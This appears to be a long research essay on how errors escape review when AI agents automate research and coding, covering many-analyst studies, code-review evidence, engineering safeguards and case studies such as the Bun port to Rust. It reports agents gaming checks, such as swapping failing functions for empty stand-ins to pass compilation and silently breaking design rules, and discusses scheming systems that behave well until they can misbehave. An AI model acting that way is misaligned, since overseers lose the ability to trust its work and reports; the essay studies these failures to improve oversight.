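Analyses of the same data show how findings can be correlated. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock-market fund. The agents disagreed a good deal. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. But all 150 fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions. The instructions may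 partly explain this, because they asked for an average change per year. An assessor who saw only the wide spread of results could easily assume that the agents had covered the reasonable methods.

The agents also became more alike when they saw one another's work. Comments from AI reviewers led 42% of them to change a measure but barely changed the spread of results. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80–99% among those that settled on the same kind of measure, largely because they copied the reports. The 150 final reports therefore can't be counted as 150 independent confirmations.

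A shared prompt can have a similar effect even if the agents have no contact. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents one paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions, even when the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real effect. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and most of the human experts who read a sample approved 78% of them. Averaging 20 reports from agents given the same belief would cancel much of their random error, but not a bias they all share.

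The evidence on the other side is also strong. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question, which 73 human teams had already studied. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Telling the agents that they held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall results, contrary to what Miao and colleagues found. The findings may differ because these agents delivered all their estimates instead of choosing one, and because the models were newer. But both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction on one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy.

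Other comparisons are mixed. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that separate AI runs often reached opposite conclusions. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared AI and human analyses of whether darker-skinned footballers receive more red cards, and 86% of the AI analyses and 76% of the human ones answered yes. The AI answers fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human answers were more evenly spread.

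None of these studies measured how often errors coincide across the different kinds of evidence in a safety assessment, so the claim that errors are more correlated in AI-made research is plausible but unproven. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. A team that correctly allowed for a 10% chance of a shared defect would reach 6 to 1 and know that it needed better evidence, while a team that used only human researchers and overlooked a 1% chance would still report 243 to 1 when the right figure was 48 to 1.

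Alizadeh and colleagues also have some evidence about how findings are turned into conclusions. When they told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which Claude Code declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. Mostly, it had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Claude Code was responding to a biased instruction, not making an accidental error, but people's conclusions can also diverge from their results. In the original study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

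### Whether later work would expose the error

Further experiments often correct errors of judgement, as they did with the aether theory, but Bowkis and colleagues think this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment research, they warn, the correction may come only after the developer has released a dangerous system. A period without incidents after release isn't much reassurance, because a scheming system might behave well until it had an opportunity to misbehave.

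Some errors can be found earlier. In the example of the five tests, the team could try them on a system it had deliberately made unsafe. The defect lets every system pass all five tests, so if the unsafe system failed any of them, the team could rule the defect out and return to 243 to 1. If it passed all five, the team would almost certainly have found the defect, since an unsafe system would do that by luck only about once in 400 attempts. This check is limited because the new system may be unsafe in a different way from the one used in the check, or better at recognising a test. Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about today's models, which are often easy to catch behaving badly because they state their intentions while reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Methods that work on them may fail on more capable systems.

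### Carlsmith's partial reply

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that companies have strong financial reasons to get better at judging AI-made work, and that their solutions may carry over to alignment. Agents that exploit flaws in their tests or tell people what they want to hear spoil research on making AI more powerful as well as safety research, so the problem should slow both. It also affects product design, business strategy and the search for cancer treatments.

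But he sees limits to this. Failures elsewhere usually do less harm than a flawed safety assessment. If a bug spoils a training run, for example, researchers can start another. The solutions may also come too late if developers automate AI research first and turn to sciences such as biology only when their systems are already dangerous.

Carlsmith's most important reservation is that some alignment research may be especially hard to judge. People can judge an attempt to raise a score by looking at the score, and in most sciences they can rely on experiments or mathematics. In philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith expects a good deal of alignment research to resemble ordinary science, but he groups part of the work on a safety assessment with philosophy and long-range forecasting,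 because it involves "stitching together diverse sources of empirical evidence into an accurate risk assessment". His reply is therefore more reassuring about the individual findings than about combining them.

Companies have reasons to get better at combining related evidence. A lender, for example, can lose a great deal of money by treating linked risks as separate. But a lender can check its estimates against thousands of past loans, while a developer that has assessed only a few generations of AI models has too few cases to tell whether its 1% risk estimates are accurate.

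Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He thinks researchers may be able to build AI systems that safely match the best human alignment researchers without major advances in the kind of work people can judge only by argument. Large numbers of automated experiments could then improve the methods for judging that work. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them, or leave recent results out of a model's training data and see whether non-experts can use the model to reach them.

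### Modelling the connections

Two remedies that Bowkis and colleagues discuss address how findings are combined. One is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which findings depend on which assumptions and attaches a probability to each link. The calculation for the five tests is a very small Bayesian network, with one possible defect linked to five results. In a real assessment, the assessor would have to state each shared assumption in the network and its probability, so others could dispute them. But the network would leave out any assumption that nobody had thought of.

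The other is *compactification*, in which an agent replaces a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it established. A second agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy determines the score. People would have less to read and fewer connections to consider. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, so if a hundred papers share a mistaken assumption, the highest-scoring new studies could well repeat the mistake.

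## What reviewers of single steps catch and miss

The calculations for a 200-step project assumed that reviewers catch 80% of wrong steps. Premise A, that reviewers judge each short output correctly, holds only if the real figure is close to 100%. Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read a colleague's proposed change (a *pull request*) before it is *merged*, or added to the shared program.

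### Code review before AI

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Of 873 programmers and testers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of a sample of 570 review comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as removing unused code. Most of the defects were small errors of logic, such as a forgotten special case, and only six comments raised a high-level problem. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain.

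The figures don't fully support that title. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of comments about defects is not the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them identify defects. The reviewers found every defect if the code had 15, but only a tenth of them if it had 150. Neither Microsoft study counted the defects that reviewers missed, so neither gives a false acceptance rate.

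Comments about design are also uncommon. *An Empirical Study of Design Discussions in Code Review* (El Zanaty, Hirao and colleagues, 2018) classified 2,817 comments from two parts of OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud computers, and found that 9% of the comments in one part and 14% in the other concerned design. Developers may discuss design somewhere else. *On the Relationship between Design Discussions and Design Quality* (Mannan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) found that 89.5% of design discussions in the Apache open-source projects took place on mailing lists.

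Reviews sometimes improve a design by accident. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019) examined 365 cases in which a review had reduced a "code smell", a sign of poor design such as an overlong function. In 95% of them, the reviewers had asked for something unrelated. When reviewers do raise a design problem directly, it seems to work. *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (2022) identified 502 comments in the same two parts of OpenStack about the gradual breakdown of the architecture, most often broken design rules, duplicated functions and parts that depend on one another in a circle. Most of the reviews that raised such a problem helped to remove it.

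### Review when AI writes most of the code

The most detailed record of how review changes when AI increases the amount of work comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. These averages count pull requests whether or not they merged, and leave out developers who were active for only a month or two. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, increased 2.31 times. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

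The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout, people approved about half of pull requests without writing anything. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

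With three times as many pull requests, these percentages imply that the number receiving a written human review rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one quadrupled. The number of reviewers grew roughly in line with the number of reviewed pull requests, so people kept reviewing at about their old pace, and most of the additional pull requests received no written human review.

The share of pull requests meant to *revert*, or undo, an earlier change fell slightly. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that such short-term measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

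A flat revert rate is reasonable evidence against one kind of harm, a bad change that soon causes visible trouble. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing it is better than repairing it. Project-level flaws rarely meet all three conditions. A customer whose invoice is for $0 may never complain. If the developer of the billing program did find the missing $49, they would probably fix it with a new change that adds up the charges before rounding, and the number of reverts would stay at zero. When a function has become too complicated over five requests, there is no single change to revert.

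The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts but 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds, so reverts became a smaller share of the total.

Studies of open-source projects disagree about how often people review AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing that does happen. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the median project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

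Both findings can be true. Suppose nine projects each review all ten of their pull requests, and a tenth merges 910 without review. Then 91% of the 1,000 pull requests go unreviewed, even though the median project reviews everything. The median is the better guide to what a team probably does, and the total to what happens to a typical piece of AI-written code.

In projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests merged without review, compared with 41% of *refactors* (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The figures for human-written changes varied much less, from 8% to 14%. Skipping review of the changes least likely to break something is sensible if the aim is to prevent faults in single steps. But much of a program's architecture changes through refactors, so this policy leaves many design decisions unexamined.

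When people review AI-written changes, they seem to put at least as much effort into them as into human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on similar ones by the same developers. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) trusted AI-written changes less at first, though they described checking them in much the same ways as human-written ones.

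*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, for both AI-written and other changes. This could mean that reviewers are reading less carefully, but the rate would also fall if changes became longer and reviewers wrote as many comments on each as before.

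Taken together, these studies suggest that premise A suffers less from careless reading than from changes that nobody reads.

### Looking for planted errors

We can't tell from comment counts how many mistakes reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many there were. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting mistakes themselves. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, did this with a paper their AI research system wrote about how mutations affect proteins. They altered 36 of the paper's claims to misrepresent the code or records behind them, after discarding candidates that seemed too easy or almost impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to look for errors. Four had the paper and the code but could not use AI. The other four also had the project's full records and an *audit agent*, an AI assistant that searches those records and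 answers questions about them.

| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The second group found 14 times as many planted errors, but each group had only four people. The groups also differed in both AI help and access to the records, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Giving both groups an AI assistant, and only one of them the records, would have isolated the effect of the records. The records probably mattered a good deal, since AI auditors working without people also did far worse when they had only the report, much as in Luo and colleagues' tests of AI scientist systems.

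Even in the better group, each person found about 10% of the errors, and the four together found at most 14 of the 36. The test was harder than most reviews because it had a tight time limit and no easy errors, so these figures probably overstate how much an ordinary reviewer misses. Both rates are still far below the 80% in the earlier calculations.

All 36 were step errors, such as a wrong number or a misdescribed method, and anyone could have found each one by comparing a single claim with the records. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well people find project-level flaws. But it is evidence against leaving all the checking until the end. Someone who checks each claim as the AI writes it can spend a few minutes on each, but someone who reads the finished paper in an hour has to divide that hour among all its claims.

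### Why careful reviewers miss flaws in the whole

A skilled reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a project-level flaw, because the evidence may not be in the step under review. In the project on protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent used a stored file of predictions. Someone who reviewed only that step would have seen ordinary code loading a file. An audit agent traced the file to an earlier download of the test data, which the researchers had told the system to avoid. The researchers went back to the last clean version and restarted with tighter controls.

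Code reviewers often lack the evidence they need because their tools mainly show them the lines that changed, not the older function that already does the same job or the internal service that the new code should have used. One programmer told Bacchelli and Bird that checking even a minor change to unfamiliar code often meant reading far more than the change. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet. When the developer approved the rounding code in the billing program, the AI hadn't written the code that would add up the rounded amounts.

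Reading the code around a change takes time, and busy reviewers cut it short first. Czerwonka and colleagues cite an average of six hours a week spent on reviewing. Suppose a developer spends those hours on 12 changes, or 30 minutes each, and needs ten minutes to compare a change with its request. That leaves 20 minutes to think about the rest of the program. If the load doubles, as it did at He and colleagues' company, each change gets 15 minutes. The developer can still check it against the request as thoroughly as before, but has only five minutes, a quarter of the earlier time, for the rest of the program.

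Making the steps smaller may not help with this. Someone reviewing five small changes to the same part of a program may have to read the surrounding code five times, or may skip it each time. Czerwonka and colleagues found that larger reviews produced a lower share of useful comments, but the drop became noticeable only at about 20 changed files. Below that size, splitting a change further may help little.

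Reviewers also tend to compare each step with the version just before it, not with the original plan. Suppose a web page loads in one second and a reviewer accepts any change that slows it by no more than 1%. A hundredth of a second is too little to notice, and ordinary variation in timing would hide it. But slowdowns compound as errors do, and after 70 such changes the page takes

1.01^70 ≈ 2.0 seconds.

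The reviewer would have rejected a single change that doubled the loading time, yet accepted 70 that did so together. A fixed limit of 1.2 seconds would have blocked the nineteenth change. Small changes add up like this only if most of them push in the same direction. If each was equally likely to speed the page up or slow it down by 1%, 70 of them would typically move the loading time by only about 8%. But new features usually add work for the computer, and people rarely ask the AI to remove features.

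The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged one, which the designers had not expected. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers judged it partly by what they had already accepted. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed soon after Challenger launched, and the seven people on board died.

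Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. NASA's idea of acceptable damage expanded, whereas the web page's reviewer never relaxed the 1% limit. Software projects can go wrong in both ways. Once a reviewer has accepted one direct write to the database, the next one looks normal, and an AI agent that copies existing patterns is more likely to propose it.

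People who join late never saw the starting point. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated the total decline. He called this *shifting baseline syndrome*. A developer who joined the web team after the fortieth change would think that a page normally takes about 1.5 seconds to load.

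### Reviewers who know the whole design

The best defence of step-by-step review is that a good reviewer who knows the whole design checks each change against both the request and the design. Such a reviewer would have rejected the change that left records out of the audit log, because it broke one of the project's invariants.

There is good evidence that knowing the code helps reviewers. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82% of programmers said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly in that it was deeper and more likely to uncover subtle defects. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues report, code authors found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. So reviewers can learn enough to be useful quite quickly, although both results rest on developers' opinions rather than a count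 of flaws.

The defence holds for flaws that break a rule the reviewer knows. It doesn't cover gradual drift. A reviewer who knows that the page should load in one second learns little from a change that adds 1% to the load time, unless someone also measures the total. The developer of the billing program may have known the whole plan and still not thought about prices below a cent. The defence also assumes that somebody knows the design, which is less likely when AI writes most of the code. Bacchelli and Bird warned that if the author of a change is the only expert, nobody else is qualified to review it. When an agent writes the change, there may be no human expert, and after many short requests the program may have a design that nobody chose.

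None of the studies described here directly compares people who review each step with people who review the finished project. The nearest evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with AI-written research papers. Checks on individual results worked well, but experts still rejected both finished papers. The comparison is limited because an AI checked the results, while people reviewed the papers.

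A direct test could extend Queen and colleagues' method. Researchers would plant both step errors and project-level flaws in one project, give some reviewers the steps in order and others the finished product, allow everyone the same total time, and count what each group found. Planting the project-level flaws would be hard because every step would have to remain correct when judged against its own request. The billing program shows that this is possible, but preparing 36 such flaws would take much more work than altering 36 claims.

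## Engineering practices that check the project as a whole

Even a careful reviewer often can't see the evidence of a project-level flaw when looking at one change at a time. Engineers have long used other practices to protect the whole project, such as settling the design before anyone writes a step and looking for faults in the assembled product.

### Safety as a property of the system

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. An engineer can test a valve to find out how reliable it is, but the safety of the chemical plant also depends on what the valve connects to and what else is happening when it opens.

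One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in December 1999, most likely because two parts that each worked did not work together. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect contact with the ground so that the software could shut down the engines. But the legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent, which could briefly set off the sensors. Engineers knew about this false signal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, so the software probably stored the signal and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

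In Leveson's method, engineers list the losses they want to prevent, state the conditions the whole system must maintain, and only then work out what each part has to do. If the lander's engines must not stop before touchdown, the software must ignore signals from the unfolding legs. In the billing program, the developer would have rounded last if they had started from the requirement for the whole invoice. The method takes time from people who understand the whole system, and it covers only the losses they think of.

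### A written design with recorded decisions

A written design describes a program's parts and how they fit together. Many teams also keep *decision records*, short notes that each give one choice, the reason for it and the alternatives. Like a register of assumptions, these records help prevent conflicting assumptions. They also help prevent designs nobody chose, because without a recorded choice, even the wording of a request can determine the program's structure. Sagenschneider cites a study by Konrad and colleagues in which changing only the wording of a prompt produced structurally different systems for the same task.

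A record such as "keep exact amounts until the invoice total" would have prevented the $49 error. But "store all amounts in whole cents", which many programmers would think prudent, would have spread the error to every part of the program. Recording the reason for a decision helps people catch such an error. If the record explains that whole cents are safe because no price is below a cent, anyone who introduces a price of $0.0049 can see that the decision no longer applies.

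The main drawback of written records is that someone has to keep them up to date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of 395 developers in which architecture documents were mostly incomplete, informal and out of date. Records also don't help people who haven't read them, as when neither the agent nor the reviewer had seen the ban on direct database writes. In research, the closest equivalent is an analysis plan that the team fixes before looking at the data, which prevents most analysis choices that would otherwise depend on the results.

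### One person answerable for the design

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, thought the most important quality of a design was *conceptual integrity*. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that a system should follow one set of ideas, even if that means leaving out some good features. To achieve this, he thought one person, or a few people who agree, should decide what the system does, while others decide how to build it. The product with three different empty screens lacked conceptual integrity, although each screen was fine on its own.

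On OS/360, Brooks had to choose who would write the specifications. Ten architects offered to do it in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said his team could do it on time and would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the programmers the job. They finished three months late anyway, with worse specifications, and he estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

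Making one person responsible for a project is a good way to prevent a design that nobody chose, but it is less effective at preventing errors from overlooked cases. The billing program had a single developer, and the error still occurred.

### Rules that a program enforces

Teams can turn part of a design into automatic checks. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes *architectural fitness functions*, which protect a program's structure as it changes, much as ordinary tests protect its behaviour. Developers write rules about the code with tools such as ArchUnit, and these rules run on every proposed change. For the customer records that skipped the audit log, a rule could allow only the internal service to use the database library. The 340-line change would have failed this check, whether or not the reviewer knew about the ban.

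These rules catch forbidden dependencies, which are hard to see in a single change, but they don't test whether the program gives the right answers. A dependency rule would have stopped the $49 error only if it enforced the right decision, for instance by letting only the invoice total code call the rounding function.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them correct. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) warns that an incomplete or mistaken set can reject a good change. The checkers also miss some dependencies. In a benchmark that *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites, ten checkers reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code. The same source says teams rarely fix the violations these tools find, though running the check automatically before each release makes fixing them easier.

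Contracts between parts are stricter because they specify what each part must provide to the others, as well as which parts may communicate. A contract covering the whole invoice would have exposed the billing error.

### Tests, reconciliation and audits

An end-to-end test runs the whole product as a user would and compares the result with what people wanted. It can catch carried-forward errors and conflicting assumptions even when no one knows where to look. But it is slower than a test of one function, and a failure doesn't show which step caused it.

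How useful the test is depends on its data. Suppose the billing developer's test customer buys three items at $2.349 each. The exact total is $7.047, which rounds to $7.05. The faulty program rounds each item to $2.35 and also prints $7.05, so the test passes. A test with 10,000 uses at $0.0049 each fails, because the invoice shows $0.00 instead of $49.00.

*Regression tests* check that whatever worked before still works after each change. They would have caught many of the cases where Sagenschneider's agent broke old rules while adding new ones. They wouldn't have caught the $49 error, because the program had never handled that invoice correctly. A developer who generated the tests by recording the program's current output would even have made $0.00 the expected answer. After the repair, a regression test would catch the error if it came back.

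*Reconciliation* makes the comparison between invoices and usage records a routine, which the company can run on real data every month before any invoice goes out. With 2,000 correct invoices, rounding can account for a difference of at most

2,000 × $0.005 = $10,

so a shortfall of $49 would stand out. Comparing only the company's totals can fail, however. If a second customer used the service 10,000 times at $0.0051, the faulty program would charge that customer $100 instead of $51. The two errors are $49 in opposite directions, and the company's total would be exactly right. The developer needs to reconcile each invoice separately. The method also requires a trustworthy independent record, which a usage log provides but a written report usually lacks.

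In a *scheduled audit*, someone examines the whole project at fixed times, whether or not anybody has proposed a change. An auditor might follow one customer's usage through to the payment, or measure a web page's loading time against its original one-second target. Audits suit problems that build up slowly, but they can find them late. If the first audit came after three months, the company would have lost $147 on the customer who should have paid $49 a month.

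Clean-up work improves a program's structure without changing what it does. It can undo designs that developed without anyone choosing them, and it is the extra work that Lehman thought every useful program needs. It can't fix the billing error, because a successful clean-up leaves every invoice unchanged.

### Experiments with written rules

Several experiments have tested how AI agents respond to designs and rules. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a task-management program with 25 API endpoints. The design split the program into services that each kept their own data and communicated only through a shared message channel.

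In three further runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the required features but no design. All 25 addresses worked each time, but none of the programs had the message channel. An AI judge gave them an average of 3.0 out of 10 for following the architecture, against 7.7 for programs built from an ordinary written description of it. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the judge scored the agents on rules they had never received. But the experiment shows that an agent can meet every functional request without producing the design its user had in mind.

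An automated check gave the three programs 96.8% for compliance and found no forbidden links between services. In the main experiment, too, the check found nothing wrong in 11 of 90 programs that the judge scored 5 or less for obeying the rules. Some of these technically obeyed the ban on direct links, for example by passing one service to another when the program started. The judge also made mistakes, once giving full marks to a program with a forbidden link.

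The format of Canedo's design mattered little for Sonnet 4.6 but a lot for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's programs provided a third of the 25 addresses when the design was in prose, and all of them when it consisted of typed contracts that the model could implement directly. Each combination of model and format had only three runs, and stronger models have since appeared. Sonnet 4.6 ran the finished program every time, GPT-5 did so in 53% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did, so teams shouldn't assume that an agent has done an end-to-end test.

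More rules can also make the work harder. Canedo cites *Constraint Decay*, in which adding architectural constraints to a fixed specification lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks. In Canedo's own design, for example, a new comment had to trigger a notification to whoever was responsible for the task, but the comment service didn't have that person's name and wasn't allowed to call the task service. In the best programs, the code that receives web requests supplied the name. Others used messier workarounds or silently broke the rule.

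### Instruction files and enforced checks

Developers usually put their rules for agents in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that these files did not generally help agents complete more tasks and raised the cost by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions well, but overviews of the code, which model makers recommend, didn't help. The paper concludes that the files are useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

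*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether agents follow an instruction file more often when a program also enforces its rules. The ContextCov tool converts the file into checks that block forbidden commands and report forbidden code, so that the agent can correct itself. On 300 repair tasks in 12 open-source projects, 67.0% of the final changes broke no rule when the agent had only the file, and 88.3% broke none when the checks were added. The remaining violations all concerned the code itself, such as its style, and not the architecture. When an AI reviewer replaced the checks, only 50.3% of the changes broke no rule.

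The figure of 67.0% is compatible with Gloaguen's finding that agents follow instructions well. Sharma's files produced about 66 checks per project. If an agent obeyed each of 66 rules 99.4% of the time, it would break none of them in

0.994^66 ≈ 67%

of its changes.

Sharma's comparison favours the tool, because the checks that guided the agent also produced the final score. People who examined a sample of the violations reported in existing code judged 83% of them genuine. A language model wrote the study's instruction files from the projects' own documents. The number of tasks solved, a more independent measure, rose from 159 to 172 of the 300, so enforcing the rules at least did not reduce it, though the average task took 29% longer.

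Timing may explain the difference between reading a rule and having it enforced. According to AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering*, a summary of a talk by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI, an agent may lose its early instructions during a long session as the software shortens its record of the work. A failed check shows the agent the rule again right after the agent breaks it.

### The port of Bun to Rust

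Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of its Zig code into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

Bun's existing test suite tested the project as a whole. It contains more than a million checks, written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code once the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted.

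Sumner kept the old design. He wanted the Rust code to look like a direct translation of the Zig so that his team would still understand it, and he left improvements for later. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, recorded the answers in a guide, and tried the guide on three files before translating all 1,448. Two AI reviewers compared each new file with the original and the guide.

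This made the port unusually suitable for step-by-step work. Each step had to reproduce exactly what the old file did, and the old files already worked together. If every translation had been exact, the whole port would have been correct too.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, a check contained a call that did necessary work. Zig always runs such a call, but Rust removes both the check and the call from the version users receive. In another, the port used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. Nobody replaced it, so Bun could handle only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. This carried-forward error got past both AI reviewers and the million checks.

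The agents also sometimes followed a request without achieving its purpose. When Sumner told them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions with errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions so that the reviewers would reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

Sumner's employer sells the model that did the work, but outsiders can check some of the account. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on many people's computers.

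### A C compiler written by parallel agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project with much less of a plan. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust.

The compiler was tested as a whole on compiler test suites, most of which it passed at 99%, and on building real programs, including the Linux operating system. When the agents reached Linux, they all found the same first fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler. If the result worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the agents could narrow down the selection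 to find the fault.

Narrowing down doesn't always work, because some files failed only in pairs. If a team divides the suspect files in half and the two files of a pair end up in different halves, both halves work. Carlini needed a further method that searches for combinations of files. This is a small example of a project-level flaw, since each file compiled correctly according to the test available for it alone.

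Carlini specified only a few parts of the design, such as how the compiler would store a program while optimising it. Each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates and another to criticise the structure. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. He added stricter regression tests, but the problem persisted as the compiler approached the limit of what the model could do.

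The compiler also needed help to pass one of its biggest tests, starting Linux on ordinary PCs. It could not produce the very compact code this requires, so it hands that part to GCC. Carlini discloses this and calls it cheating, but anyone who only checked whether Linux started would not have known. The keyword bug that Ding and colleagues found was also in this compiler, despite all its tests.

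Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and expects design and stewardship to matter more as AI takes over writing code.

### OpenAI's agent-written codebase

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product in which agents wrote every line, about a million in five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work through some 1,500 pull requests, and people did not have to review them.

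The engineers set the design and had programs enforce it. Each area of the product has a fixed series of layers, from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Automatic checks reject any other dependency, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix it. The team also stores its design documents, plans and decision logs with the code, because an agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat or someone's memory.

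Lopopolo reports two main failures. The team first put all its guidance into one large instruction file, which crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and had an agent search for outdated pages. The agents also copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Now background agents look for violations of written principles and propose fixes. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

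It is less clear how the whole product was tested. Agents can start the program, operate it through a browser and check its logs, and several hundred people inside OpenAI use it. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) thinks that the practices mainly protect the code's internal quality, and that checks of what the product does are missing. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her criticism about missing checks is fair for the whole product but a little strong for single features, which the agents do try out in the running program.

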